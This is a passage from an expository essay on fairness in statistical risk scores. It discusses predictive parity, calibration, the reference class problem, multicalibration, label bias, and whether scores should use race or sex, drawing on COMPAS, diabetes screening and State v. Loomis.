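For the invented court, the best such rule detains 20 people from A and 60 from B. It detains everyone with a 60% risk and randomly chosen people with a 30% risk, 10 of the 30 in A and 30 of the 40 in B. In both groups, 45% of the people detained and 15% of the people released would offend, so predictive parity holds exactly. But a person with a 30% risk has a one-in-three chance of being detained in A and a three-in-four chance in B. The court's net gain falls from 70 to 64.

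This rule uses a lottery only among people with the same risk, because the edges of the two groups' possible pairs happen to cross at that point. Step 4 usually affects people with different risks too. Baumann and colleagues proved that, in every group but one, the best rule with predictive parity then selects some people over others who have a higher probability of the outcome.

Benger and Ligett tried their method on FICO credit scores. Without a fairness constraint, 91% of white applicants and 79% of black applicants predicted to repay did so. Among applicants predicted to default, 20% of white applicants and 13% of black applicants repaid. Their method equalized these rates across the two groups at 91% and 23%, and reduced accuracy from 88.2% to 86.8%. No cut-off alone could produce those rates for white applicants. When they applied the method to COMPAS, the most accurate rule selected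 every black defendant with a score of 5 or more. For white defendants, the rule required a lottery, and the closest simple cut-off was 6.

Predictive parity is a poor test of whether a court applies one threshold, because a court that knew everyone's true risk and applied the same threshold to everyone could still fail it. Northpointe nevertheless relied on predictive parity to defend COMPAS.

As a partial solution, Canetti and colleagues suggest referring some cases to another decision-maker. Suppose the invented court refers 30 people from each group, leaving the 70 pairs with equal risks that Beigang's matching produced. A single cut-off again gives equal error rates and predictive parity among these pairs. Someone still has to decide about the other 60 people, and Canetti and colleagues recognise that the impossibility theorems apply to the whole process.

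### Coarse bands and the COMPAS check

Many tools report only a few bands, such as low, medium and high risk. If a tool sorts people into bands by true risk, with the same boundaries for everyone, a court that detains everyone in the high band applies one threshold to true risk. But Corbett-Davies and Goel explain that such bands will often fail a test of sufficiency when the groups' risk distributions differ, because one group's members may be nearer the top of a band. A "high risk" band made up of the invented court's detainees would fail that test.

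A failed test is more informative when the band is narrow. If everyone in a band has a true risk between 20% and 30%, each group's outcome rate must also lie in that range, so the rates can differ by at most ten percentage points. A larger gap, if too big to be chance, means that the boundaries on true risk are not the same for both groups. In a band from 25% to 100%, the rates could differ by up to 75 points even if both groups were held to the same boundaries.

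Bands can also pass the calibration test because their boundaries on true risk differ between groups. Corbett-Davies and Goel construct three calibrated bands for two groups in this way. A court that detains everyone in the high band then jails some members of one group while releasing equally risky members of the other. The rule that jails 20 people from A and 60 from B has a similar effect with two bands. It passes the test exactly, although people with a 30% risk are more than twice as likely to go to jail if they belong to B.

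The best-known check of COMPAS uses individual scores instead of broad bands. At a score of seven, 60% of white and 61% of black defendants reoffended. This close match was not a coincidence, since Corbett-Davies and colleagues found that the two groups had similar rates at other scores too. The figures at seven are better evidence about a cut-off there than Northpointe's comparison of everyone rated medium or high risk, which includes people far above the cut-off. If a judge used that cut-off, black and white defendants at the margin would have roughly the same average risk of rearrest.

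The check counted rearrests for any crime, so it does not establish that a seven indicates the same risk of violence in both groups. It also compared defendants only by race, but women with a seven reoffended less often than men with the same score. Equal averages also do not mean that everyone with a seven is equally risky. Even if other information in the court's files could separate the more dangerous of these defendants from the less dangerous, a cut-off on the score would treat them all alike.

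## Can a person's true risk be known?

A defendant's true risk depends on which features the court knows, so it can change when the court learns more about him. In the invented groups, 30 people in A and 40 in B have a true risk of 30%. Suppose the court learns which of these 70 people use drugs.

| | People | Would offend | New true risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, uses drugs | 10 | 6 | 60% |
| A, does not | 20 | 3 | 15% |
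| B, uses drugs | 10 | 6 | 60% |
| B, does not | 30 | 6 | 20% |

With the longer file and the same 25% threshold, the court releases 50 people it would have jailed using the shorter file. It detains 20 people from A and 40 from B, down from 40 and 70, and its net gain rises from 70 to 84. The court follows the single-threshold rule both times, but the longer file shows that one person in A is four times as likely to offend as another who counted as equally risky on the shorter file.

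Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, doubts that there is a final figure at which a person's estimated risk would stop changing if a court kept adding features. He calls this hypothetical figure "deep" risk. Suppose an insurer wants to know the chance that a man called Sam will die within a year. As the insurer adds details, fewer people match Sam, until only he is left and there is no frequency to observe. With enough detail, even a coin toss might become predictable, and its probability would then be 0 or 1.

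Outcomes alone cannot show whether a person has a true risk. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, compare two worlds. In one, the chance of rain is 50% every day. In the other, God picked half of all days at random before the start of time, and rain is certain on those days and impossible on the rest. The weather records would look the same in both worlds. In the same way, a court's records cannot show whether a hundred defendants each had a 30% chance of offending, or thirty were certain to offend and the rest certain not to.

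### The reference class problem

When we estimate a person's risk from what happened to similar people, the estimate depends on whom we count as similar. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach called this the *reference class problem*. A reference class is the group we use for comparison.

*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) illustrates the reference class problem with a well-known puzzle about a rodeo. Of the 1,000 people who attended, only 10 paid. The crowd included 10 former Boy Scouts, 9 of whom paid, and 3 Canadians, 2 of whom paid. Alfred is the only Canadian former Boy Scout. The chance that he sneaked in is 99% if we compare him with the whole crowd, 33% with the Canadians and 10% with the Scouts.

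With these exact numbers, Alfred must have paid. Nine Scouts and two Canadians paid, which would be 11 people if no one were in both groups. Only 10 people paid, so one of them must be both a Scout and a Canadian, and only Alfred is both. The puzzle works if at least 11 people paid.

Some reference classes are worse than others. The historian John Hope Franklin, a black member of the Cosmos Club in Washington, recalled that a white woman there gave him her coat check and ordered him to fetch her coat. Most of the club's attendants were black and few of its members were, but all the attendants wore uniforms. She grouped Franklin with all the black people in the building, when she could have grouped him with those not in uniform. The single-threshold rule forbids this mistake because it requires a court to use every feature it knows about a person. The rule helps less with Alfred, because nobody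 else shares all his features.

In *The reference class problem is your problem too* (Hájek, 2007), the philosopher Alan Hájek argues that a probability always relates an event to a condition. The chance that Alfred paid is 90% given that he was a Scout, and 67% given that he is Canadian. These figures don't conflict, and no further figure is his real probability. The definition of true risk, Pr(Y = 1 | X = x), is already conditional in this way. Hájek concedes that the problem of which figure to act on remains. The single-threshold rule has this problem too, because someone has to decide what goes into X.

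Hu uses the reference class problem to argue against a common defence of calibration, that a calibrated score "means the same thing" for everyone who receives it. For example, a tool might give a score of 8 out of 10 to people in eight groups of equal size. The table shows the share of each group that has the outcome.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Black, aged 35 | 80% | 80% |
| Black, aged 20 | 100% | 60% |
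| White, aged 35 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 20 | 90% | 70% |

Every row averages 80%, so a score of 8 is calibrated by race, by age and by the two together. But 92.5% of the men with this score have the outcome, compared with 67.5% of the women. Emily is a white woman of 20 with a score of 8. Her probability of the outcome is 80% if we group her by race or by age, 67.5% if we group her by sex and 70% if we group her by all three.

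Hu argues that Emily's score has a settled meaning only if the tool is calibrated in every group she belongs to, and that only a perfect predictor can meet this condition for everyone. If a predictor is ever wrong, we can define a group of the people it was wrong about. If we already knew the right reference class for each person, we could look up the probability for that class and would not need to rely on calibration.

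This is a good argument against treating calibration by race as proof that each person's score is right. Suppose a court has a threshold of 75% and knows everyone's race, age and sex. Emily's true risk is then 70%, so she should go free, but a judge who reads her score of 8 as an 80% risk will jail her.

The argument weakens the single-threshold rule less. Nobody can pick out the people a predictor is wrong about until the outcomes are known. True risk is calibrated in every group that the court can define from the features on file, and the rule requires nothing more. Emily could still object that the file contains the wrong features.

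Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, says the reference class problem "is not actually a problem". On his account, every probability comes from somebody's method of simplifying a situation and calculating a number. Even roulette odds depend on the method used. In the 1960s, Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon built a device that predicted the wheel better than the standard odds did, and used it in casinos. Different methods work well for different sets of cases, so we should choose one that works for the sets we care about.

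Höltgen supports this with a proof that a decision-maker can correctly calculate a policy's total benefit in advance if predictions add up to the right number of events in each set of cases with the same stakes. The risks of the invented court's 110 detainees add up to 45 offences. If 45 of them would have offended, the net gain is 70, whether or not anyone had a personal probability of 30%.

The argument that a single threshold produces the best overall results doesn't depend on individual probabilities, but the argument that it treats like cases alike is harder to defend without them. If a defendant asks why the court compared him with these people and not some others, pointing to good overall results doesn't do much to answer him.

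### Testing forecasts about individuals

Dawid suggests starting with forecasts about individuals and testing them against what happens to groups. Suppose it rains every second day, and a forecaster announces a 50% chance of rain every evening. Dawid describes four tests, each stricter than the one before:

1. The average forecast must match the share of days with rain. Our forecaster passes.
2. Among days with the same forecast, it must rain that often. He passes again, because all his forecasts are 50%.
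3. The average forecast must match the share of rainy days in any subset chosen without looking at the weather. He fails, because it rains on all the odd days or on none of them.
4. The match must also hold in any subset chosen with the forecaster's own information, such as Tuesdays that follow two days of rain.

If two forecasters use the same information and both pass all four tests, their forecasts must get closer together over time. This result doesn't assume that a true probability of rain exists. But it holds only in the limit. A forecaster could change his figures for any finite number of days and still pass, so the theorem doesn't determine the probability for tomorrow, or for one defendant. Also, no general method is sure to produce forecasts that pass.

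The tests are simple when the forecaster has very little information. For example, the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide sorts people into nine categories. A forecaster who knows only a person's category passes if and only if his forecast for each category equals that category's reoffending rate.

Dawid says "there are no such things" as objective individual risks, but he would still make forecasts. If he had to assess a prisoner for parole, he would use everything he knew about the man and ask to be judged on his own past forecasts. He also sees a case for using only a few features, because forecasts based on them are easier to check, and suggests that a statute could list them. That would give true risk a definite meaning in court, though a prisoner might still appeal on the grounds that the list left out something important about him.

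### When two good tools disagree

Two tools can be equally accurate and still rate many of the same people differently, which computer scientists call *predictive multiplicity*. Suppose a court has 100 new defendants and two tools, one based only on drug use and the other only on employment.

| | Defendants | Would offend | Drug tool | Job tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses drugs, no job | 20 | 10 (50%) | 32% | 32% |
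| Uses drugs, has a job | 30 | 6 (20%) | 32% | 16% |
| No drugs, no job | 30 | 6 (20%) | 16% | 32% |
| No drugs, has a job | 20 | 2 (10%) | 16% | 16% |

Both tools are calibrated, and both have a mean squared error of 0.176. With a threshold of 25%, a court using either tool would jail 50 people, but its decisions would differ for 60 of the 100 defendants depending on the tool. For example, it would jail a drug user with a job under one tool and release the same person under the other. Both tools lead the court to jail too many people, because a court that knows both facts should detain only the 20 people in the first row.

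*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced *multicalibration*, which requires scores to be calibrated within every group on a list, including groups that overlap. A developer can achieve this by repeatedly finding people in a listed group who have the same score but whose outcome rate noticeably differs from that score, then changing their score to match the rate.

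Each correction lowers the mean squared error by

μ × Δ²

where μ is the share of the population whose scores she corrects and Δ is the size of the correction. The error cannot fall below zero, so she must eventually run out of large corrections to make. In the example, the drug tool gives 32% to the 20 drug users without jobs, and half of them would offend. Raising their score to 50% lowers the error by 0.2 × 0.18², or about 0.0065. If the list includes people with jobs and people without, similar corrections in the other rows turn the tool's scores into the true risks of 50%, 20%, 20% and 10%.

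Hébert-Johnson and colleagues showed that for any collection of large groups, there is a multicalibrated predictor only slightly more complicated than a description of the groups. But multicalibration doesn't protect groups that are left out of the collection or too small to measure. It also doesn't determine a unique set of scores. Two tools could be multicalibrated for the same collection and still disagree about many people, for example because one also uses age and the other also uses schooling.

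In 2021, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a broader standard called *outcome indistinguishability*. A tester sees a defendant's features and an outcome, and guesses whether the outcome really happened or a computer drew it at random using the tool's probability. The tool passes if no tester from an agreed set can do noticeably better than chance. In stricter versions, the testers also see the tool's scores or even its code. A passing tool's probabilities are as good as the true ones for anything these testers can check, but they need not be true. In the world where God chose the rainy days, a constant forecast of 50% would pass unless some tester could work out God's choices.

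Roth and colleagues take a different approach, which needs no list of groups because the disagreements between two tools supply them. Their procedure, called Reconcile, works like this:

1. Decide how big a difference between two scores matters, say 5 percentage points, and find everyone whose scores differ by more than that.
2. Divide these people according to which tool gives them the higher score.
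3. In each part, compare both tools' average scores with the outcome rate in data that neither tool has learned from. The averages are more than 5 points apart and there is only one outcome rate, so at least one tool must be wrong by more than 2.5 points.
4. Make whichever correction reduces the error most.
5. Repeat until the tools disagree about only a small share of people.

In the example, the drug tool gives 32% to employed drug users, of whom 20% would offend, so Reconcile lowers that score to 20%. The job tool gives the same people 16%, which is close enough to 20%. The next correction lowers the job tool's score for unemployed people who don't use drugs, also from 32% to 20%. The two tools' scores now differ by at most 4 points for anyone, so the procedure stops. But both tools still give 32% to the 20 people whose true risk is 50%. If the threshold were 40%, all 20 would be wrongly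 released under either tool, because their true risk is above it.

Roth and colleagues say they can guarantee that two tools will agree, but not that their estimates will be true. Still, every correction makes a tool more accurate, so a court with two equally accurate tools that disagree widely can always improve at least one of them. The corrected tool may be of a different kind from the original, such as a scoring sheet with exceptions added. Researchers who compare only tools of one kind can therefore keep finding disagreements.

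The procedure needs a fair amount of data. Roth and Tolbert consider two tools with mean squared errors of at most 0.1, which is better than the invented court's 0.162. They calculate that getting the tools to agree to within 5 points on 95% of people would take about 800 rounds of correction and up to 34,000 records, more than five times the 6,150 defendants in ProPublica's table for Broward County. Their calculation leaves out constant factors, and the explicit formula in the earlier paper allows up to 25,600 rounds with the same settings. However, the number of records needed doesn't grow with the number of features or the complexity of the tools.

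Two tools' agreement about most people doesn't help those about whom they disagree. Roth and colleagues imagine a man called Kasey, who is among the 1% about whom two reconciled tools still disagree. They argue that because there are few people like Kasey, it is feasible for a court to send their cases to a panel of experts, or to give them the benefit of the doubt by using the lower score.

That works less well if the people in dispute mostly belong to one minority. Roth and colleagues prove that, in any group, the average scores from two reconciled tools differ by at most

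α/μ + ε

where α is the share of all people about whom the tools may still disagree, ε is the difference that counts as a disagreement and μ is the group's share of the population. Suppose α is 1% and ε is 1 point. For a group that makes up half the population, the averages can differ by at most 3 points. For a group that makes up 2%, the limit is 51 points, which is hardly a guarantee at all.

### Records of the wrong thing

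All these procedures check scores against recorded outcomes. If the records are wrong, two tools can give similar scores and pass every test while both misestimate the risk of the actual crime, illness or default.

*Label bias* is error in the recorded outcome that differs between groups. Suppose 100 young men in each of two neighbourhoods have identical files apart from their address, and 40 in each neighbourhood would commit a drug offence if released. The police catch half the offenders in one neighbourhood and three quarters in the other, which they patrol more heavily. The records therefore show new arrests for 20% of the men in the first neighbourhood and 30% in the second. A court that detains anyone with at least a 25% risk of arrest jails all the men from the heavily patrolled neighbourhood and none from the other, although the two groups are equally likely to offend.

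If the police never arrest an innocent person, the risk of arrest is r × q, where r is the risk of offending and q is the share of offenders the police catch. A threshold t on the risk of arrest is therefore equivalent to a threshold of t/q on the risk of offending. In the example, the threshold on the risk of offending is 50% in the lightly patrolled neighbourhood and 33% in the other.

More arrest records would not solve this problem, because they would only give a more precise estimate of r × q. A separate model for each neighbourhood would reproduce the gap. The court needs outside evidence about q, such as surveys that ask people about crimes they have committed or suffered, or an outcome that the police record more evenly. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that developers often predict arrests for violent crime because researchers believe these arrests are less prone to the bias.

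The best-known example is a commercial tool that helped American health systems choose patients for extra care, which Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019). The tool was meant to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but it predicted how much each patient's care would cost. Black patients cost about $1,800 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had less access to care.

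The scores were well calibrated for cost, but not for illness. Patients in the top 3% of scores automatically qualified for consideration. At that cut-off, black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8, so a black patient had to be sicker to qualify. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing this gap would raise the black share of patients above the cut-off from 17.7% to 46.5%.

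The hospital could reduce this problem because it had records of illness as well as cost. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top group when the researchers trained a model to predict cost, and 26.7% when they trained one to predict active chronic illnesses. Diagnoses are also an imperfect measure, because someone who rarely sees a doctor may have unrecorded illnesses. A court has a harder task because it usually has no second set of records that comes closer to actual crime.

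Courts also can't observe whether the defendants they jail would have offended if released. Suppose two groups of 100 defendants have the same recorded features, and 30 in each group would offend. A judge releases everyone in the first group. In the second, she talks to the defendants and releases the 60 who seem safest. She judges character well, so only 9 of those 60 offend, while 21 of the 40 she jails would have. Among released defendants, the offending rate is 30% in the first group and 15% in the second.

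A tool that learns from these records will rate the first group above a 25% threshold and the second below it, even though the true risk on the recorded features is 30% in both. This is called the *selective labels* problem. Neither adding more cases from the same judge nor fitting a separate model for each group would correct the error. Recording what the judge noticed in her conversations would help, as would studying similar defendants who happened to come before a judge who released nearly everyone.

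### Faults that better data can repair

A feature can predict the outcome differently in different groups, even if the outcome is recorded accurately. Corbett-Davies and Goel call this a problem of *subgroup validity*, a term from the legal scholar Ian Ayres. Suppose people with two past arrests have a 20% risk of violence if they come from a heavily policed neighbourhood and a 30% risk if they come from a lightly policed one. If the two groups are equally large, a single model estimates everyone's risk at 25%, and the court jails them all. Separate models give 20% and 30%, so the court releases the people from the heavily policed neighbourhood. Group-specific models can fix this problem, but only if the outcomes are recorded accurately.

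Separate models for each group cannot recover information that is missing from the file. If clerks have lost half of one group's criminal records, people with long histories can look the same as people with none. A separate model can calibrate the scores for that group, but it will give many risky and harmless people the same score unless someone finds the lost records.

Errors from small samples are easier to deal with. Suppose people with a certain combination of features have a true risk of 20%, and a court estimates it from 100 past cases. There is about a 13% chance that at least 25 of those 100 people offended, in which case the estimate would put everyone with these features over the threshold. With 10,000 cases, the chance of such an error is practically zero. Errors in both directions are more likely for a minority with few past cases, and more records from that minority would reduce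 them.

The extra records have to come from people like those the tool judges poorly. Corbett-Davies and Goel mention commercial programs that had trouble identifying the gender of dark-skinned people, possibly because popular collections of photographs contained few dark-skinned faces. Adding more light-skinned faces would not have helped. Similarly, a county can't fix a tool that doesn't suit its residents by collecting more cases from another county where the same features predict different behaviour.

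Small samples also make it harder to check a tool. Petersen, Ganz and colleagues (2023), in *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models*, warn that standard measures of calibration error depend on sample size. Suppose a score of 25% is exactly right in two groups, and an auditor has a sample of 100 people from one and 10,000 from the other. The observed rate will typically miss 25% by three or four points in the smaller sample and by less than half a point in the larger one, by chance. The auditor could wrongly conclude that the tool works less well for the smaller group. Petersen and colleagues propose a measure that is less sensitive to sample size.

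### When a court can meet the criterion

A court doesn't have to know anyone's exact risk. It only has to know whether that risk is above or below the threshold. In the original invented groups, nobody has a risk between 10% and 30%, so a court whose estimates were always within 4 points of the truth would decide every case correctly. To apply one threshold to true risk exactly, a court needs the following:

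- A settled list of features, and a tool that makes full use of them.
- Records of the event the court actually cares about, or reliable knowledge of how often the records are wrong in each group.
- Outcomes for people like those it would detain, or good reason to believe that released and detained people with the same features are equally risky.
- Enough cases to tell which side of the threshold each combination of features falls on. With more than a few features, no court will have enough cases for every combination, so it also needs a model that combines the features correctly.

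If these conditions hold only roughly, the court can still come close to applying the same threshold of true risk to everyone. Suppose every estimate is within e of the true risk, and the court detains everyone with an estimate of t or more and releases everyone else. It will never detain anyone whose true risk is below t − e, or release anyone whose true risk is t + e or more. With a threshold of 25% and errors of at most 3 percentage points, equally risky people can be treated differently only if their true risk is between 22% and 28%.

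Multicalibration and Reconcile cannot establish such a limit for each person. Multicalibration makes scores right on average in large groups that someone has listed, and Reconcile makes two tools agree about most people. To know how wrong its estimate might be for one defendant, a court has to rely on assumptions about how his features combine, and these are hardest to check for people with unusual combinations.

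## Must the score use group membership, and may it?

A court choosing the features for a score must decide whether to include a *protected attribute*, a characteristic such as race or sex on which the law restricts differential treatment. A *blind score* leaves that attribute out. If the attribute helps to predict the outcome, a single cut-off on a blind score can amount to different cut-offs on true risk for different groups, even though leaving the attribute out looks like the simplest way to treat people equally.

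Suppose 1,000 defendants have the same record. Of these, 700 are men with a true risk of 30% and 300 are women with a true risk of 15%. Of the 1,000, 210 men and 45 women would offend, so a score that ignores sex gives everyone a risk of 25.5%. A court with a 25% threshold would jail all of them. If the score used sex, the court would jail only the men.

| Score | Men detained | Women detained | Offences prevented | Net gain |
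|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | 700 | 300 | 255 | 20 |
| Uses sex | 700 | 0 | 210 | 140 |

As before, each prevented offence adds 4 to the net gain and each detention subtracts 1. The blind court detains 300 women to prevent 45 offences. That is almost seven detentions per prevented offence, though by the court's own values preventing an offence justifies at most four.

If men make up 70% of the people with each record and are always twice as risky as women with the same record, the blind court's score for a record is 0.7m + 0.3(m/2), or 0.85m, where m is a man's risk. The score reaches the 25% threshold when a man's risk is 29.4% and a woman's is 14.7%, so the court jails women at half the risk at which it jails men.

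A blind score can also help the riskier group. With 500 men and 500 women, the blind score is 22.5%, so the court releases everyone, including 500 men whose true risk is 30%. A woman with this record has a 15% risk, but the court jails her if men make up at least two thirds of the people who share the record, and releases her otherwise.

A supporter of blind scores could answer that true risk depends on the features, and that 25.5% is correct for someone whose sex is unknown. That answer works for a court that doesn't know which defendants are women. But a court that has each defendant's sex on file and ignores it resembles the county whose scoring sheet ignored age. To defend that court, the supporter needs a reason for leaving out sex that doesn't also apply to age.

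Blind scores usually fail calibration within groups too. Among people with a score of 25.5%, 30% of the men and 15% of the women would offend. Corbett-Davies and Goel call miscalibration and blindness equivalent in practice, because accurate estimates that can use group membership are calibrated and blind ones typically aren't. Calibration within each sex therefore usually requires a score that depends on sex.

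### When blindness costs nothing

Sex may predict offending only because it is correlated with another factor, such as drug use. Suppose that drug users in the example have a 35% risk and everyone else has a 10% risk, regardless of sex.

| | Men | Women | True risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses drugs | 560 | 60 | 35% |
| Does not | 140 | 240 | 10% |

These figures give the same averages as before, 30% for men and 15% for women. But once the court knows who uses drugs, a defendant's sex adds no information about risk. A blind score that includes drug use leads the court to jail 620 people and prevent 217 offences, a net gain of 248. The score that used sex without drug use gained only 140, because it led the court to jail 140 low-risk men and release 60 high-risk women.

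Corbett-Davies and Goel say developers can safely remove a protected attribute when it adds no predictive power. They point out that if race and sex add nothing, a developer with enough data on white men could build an accurate tool for everybody from those records alone. Yet people who want scores that ignore protected attributes often want the training data to represent every group. Representative data matter most when the groups differ, which is also when the protected attribute is useful.

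Blindness is also harmless if the information it discards would not move anyone across the threshold. If the men in the example had a risk of 45% and the women 30%, the court would jail them all with either score. Such cases are less likely when risks are spread continuously. Corbett-Davies and Goel prove that no blind rule can produce the best expected results if some people's true risks and blind scores are close to the threshold and people with the same blind score vary in true risk. This is because a blind score at the threshold is an average, so some of the people who receive it must have true risks below the threshold and others above it. The theorem doesn't determine how much worse a blind rule does, and the difference could be very small.

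Removing an attribute also doesn't prevent discrimination. Until the 1960s, officials in parts of the United States used literacy tests, which didn't mention race, to keep black citizens from voting. Some people therefore want to remove *proxies* as well, meaning features that reveal a person's group. But removing them all would leave little to predict with because, as Corbett-Davies and Goel reply, nearly every common predictor is correlated with race or sex to some extent. They add that some of these predictors, such as education in hiring, may be legitimate.

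### COMPAS scores for women

The COMPAS scores in Broward County did not take sex into account. Corbett-Davies and Goel found that about 55% of women with a score of seven reoffended, compared with about 65% of men. A woman with a seven reoffended about as often as a man with a five, and this two-point difference held across the range of scores. A judge who detained men with a score of seven or more, and wanted to apply the same standard to women, should have detained only women with a score of about nine or more.

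ProPublica had briefly reported the same pattern in 2016. Among defendants rated high-risk, 47.5% of women and 61.2% of men reoffended within two years. This finding attracted far less attention than the comparison by race, although here the same score did indicate different risks of rearrest for women and men.

The exact percentages may be off. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a mistake in the two-year datasets that other researchers often use. ProPublica had applied a cut-off date to people who did not reoffend but not to those who did, so it kept too many reoffenders and made the rates too high. In their 2018 version, Corbett-Davies and Goel put the reoffending rates at a score of seven below 50% for women and above 60% for men. Both versions show a substantial gap between the sexes. Part of the gap could reflect policing, if officers are less likely to arrest women who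 offend than men who offend.

According to Corbett-Davies and Goel, some judges already mentally lower women's scores, and Wisconsin uses separate tools for men and women. A separate tool is easier to check than a judge's mental adjustment. The Broward researchers also argue that a county that used sex in its scores could detain fewer people, particularly women, without reducing public safety.

### Race in diabetes screening

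Doctors in the United States often decide whom to test for diabetes by age and body mass index (BMI), which is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres. In 2021, the US Preventive Services Task Force recommended testing people aged 35 to 70 with a BMI of 25 or more. In *Diabetes Screening by Race and Ethnicity in the United States*, Aggarwal, Bibbins-Domingo and colleagues (2022) asked at what BMI people in other groups have the same risk as white Americans with a BMI of 25.

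Physician's Weekly (2022) reported that 1.4% of white Americans aged 35 with a BMI of 25 had diabetes, compared with 3.0% of Hispanic, 3.5% of black and 3.8% of Asian Americans of the same age and BMI. Asian Americans had the same risk as white Americans with a BMI of 25 at a BMI of only 20, Hispanic Americans at 18.5 and black Americans below 18.5. Using the same BMI cut-off for everyone therefore meant that minority patients had to have a much higher risk of diabetes than white patients before they qualified for a test.

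A statistical model that uses age and BMI but not race has the same fault. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) found that such a model underestimated risk for Asian, black and Hispanic patients and overestimated it for white patients. Corbett-Davies and Goel calculate that doctors who applied a 1.5% cut-off to its scores would in effect test white patients whose risk was at least 1%, but Asian patients only if their risk was at least 3%.

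Coots, Saghafian and colleagues, including Goel, measured the benefit of a model that corrects this in *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening* (2023), using survey data from about 18,000 people. They set the cost of a test, including the patient's time, at 1 and the benefit of detecting diabetes at 70. For a patient with risk r, a test is then worth 70r − 1, which is zero at a risk of about 1.4%. To express the results in money, they assumed that a test costs $100.

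| Group | Same recommendation with or without race | Average gain per person from using race |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | 84% | $7.77 |
| White | 93% | $1.60 |
| Hispanic | 96% | 5 cents |
| Black | 97% | 4 cents |

Over the whole population, the average gain was about $1.50 per person. It is small partly because most people are far enough from the threshold that a better estimate doesn't change the doctor's advice. The people whose advice does change are mostly near the threshold, where a test is worth about what it costs. A test is worth $40 more than it costs for a patient with a 2% risk, and $30 less than it costs for a patient with a 1% risk.

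An average of $1.50 can hide larger effects. The gain for Asian Americans is almost $50 for each person whose recommendation changes, and $1.50 each across 100 million adults would total $150 million. The results also assume that detecting diabetes is equally valuable at any age and in every group. Coots and colleagues say that the benefits of using race are probably larger if the value of detection differs between groups.

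Coots and colleagues also warn that the benefits of using race could be much larger when there aren't enough tests for everyone who would gain from one. Suppose the health system could test only the riskiest half of Americans, which would put the cut-off at about 6%. Someone at that cut-off would lose out by not being tested, because the test would be worth $320 more than it costs. They estimate that using race would then help minority patients about ten times as much as it would without the limit. Because the number of tests is fixed, some of that gain would come from white patients who would no longer be tested.

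The small gains in diabetes screening do not show that blind scores do little harm to women in court, because a defendant at the court's threshold can lose her freedom through a mistake, while a patient near the screening threshold has little to lose.

### Reasons to leave the attribute out

Some doctors worry that formulas that include race encourage people to think races are biologically different. The difference in diabetes rates probably has many causes, both environmental and genetic, but a patient who learns that her race raised her score may take it to mean that her race is biologically different, and feel insulted. Several hospitals have stopped adjusting a common estimate of kidney function for race, partly because of this worry and partly, Coots and colleagues report, because the adjustment might have given black patients lower priority for transplants.

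If patients lose trust in their doctors and stay away, the harm could easily exceed $1.50 per person. Coots and colleagues accept that important reasons against using race in diabetes screening may outweigh its benefits. This is a notable concession, since Goel has argued for years that blind scores can hurt the people they are meant to protect. But the researchers did not measure stigma or lost trust, so they could not determine whether those harms outweigh the benefits.

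Sex-specific scores in court could also reduce trust, because defendants may think the court holds men and women to different standards. Corbett-Davies and Goel think the same complaint applies, perhaps more persuasively, to blind scores. In the example with 1,000 defendants, the blind court jails women at a lower level of risk than men. But this is hard to see from the outside, and a man who is jailed when a woman with the same record would go free may not be reassured by the explanation.

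Another objection is that race and sex are crude stand-ins for the real causes of risk. Advocate General Kokott (2010), advising the European Union's highest court in *Association Belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and Others*, raised it against sex-based insurance premiums. She wrote that life expectancy depends heavily on people's jobs, diet, drug use, exercise and social conditions, and that men's and women's habits have become more alike. Insurers use sex because it is easy to record, and in her view convenience does not justify direct discrimination.

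The objection is convincing when the decision-maker can record the causes. The court that knew who used drugs did better than the one that knew only who was male, and did not need to treat men and women differently. But the causes may be unknown or hard to measure. Coots and colleagues gave their blind model ten more facts about each patient, including waist size, family history of diabetes, income and health insurance, and it was still miscalibrated by race. A doctor who refuses to use race until someone finds the missing causes will fail to test some Asian patients who would benefit.

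The case for using race is weakest when the score imposes a burden on a group that has already suffered injustice. Suppose a court sees equal numbers of black and white defendants with the same record, and a history of exclusion from good schools and jobs has left the black defendants with a risk of 28% and the white defendants with a risk of 20%. A score that ignores race gives everyone 24%, which is below the court's threshold for detention, so the court releases them all. If the score uses race, the court jails all the black defendants and none of the white ones.

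The single-threshold rule requires that result if the court knows everyone's race and the risk estimates are correct. The court would prevent some crime, but it would also add jail to the disadvantages that raised these defendants' risk, which Hellman calls compounding injustice. And if the risk estimates come from arrest records that exaggerate offending by black people, a score that uses race will reproduce the exaggeration more accurately. In diabetes screening, by contrast, a higher score brings an Asian patient care she might otherwise miss.

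### Sex in sentencing, pensions and insurance

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered a risk tool's use of a defendant's sex. A judge had ruled out probation for Eric Loomis partly because his COMPAS scores suggested that he was very likely to reoffend. Loomis argued, among other things, that the judge had violated his right to due process by using a score that took his sex into account.

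The court rejected this argument. It reasoned that a tool that ignores the difference between men and women will misclassify both, and that using sex to improve accuracy serves defendants as well as institutions. It also held that Loomis had not proved that the judge relied on his sex in sentencing him.

Because COMPAS is a trade secret, the parties disagreed about how it used sex. Loomis believed that being male counted as a risk factor. The state said that the tool asked men and women the same questions and then compared each person with others of the same sex. Treating maleness as a risk factor would raise a man's score. But if men generally have higher raw scores, comparing Loomis only with other men would give him a lower rank than comparing him with everybody.

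The court saw no need to decide which description was right, which weakens its argument from accuracy. If the state was right, the tool may have had the same fault as race-norming, described earlier. A man and a woman could get the same score even though the man was more dangerous, which could make the score a worse guide to true risk than one that ignored sex.

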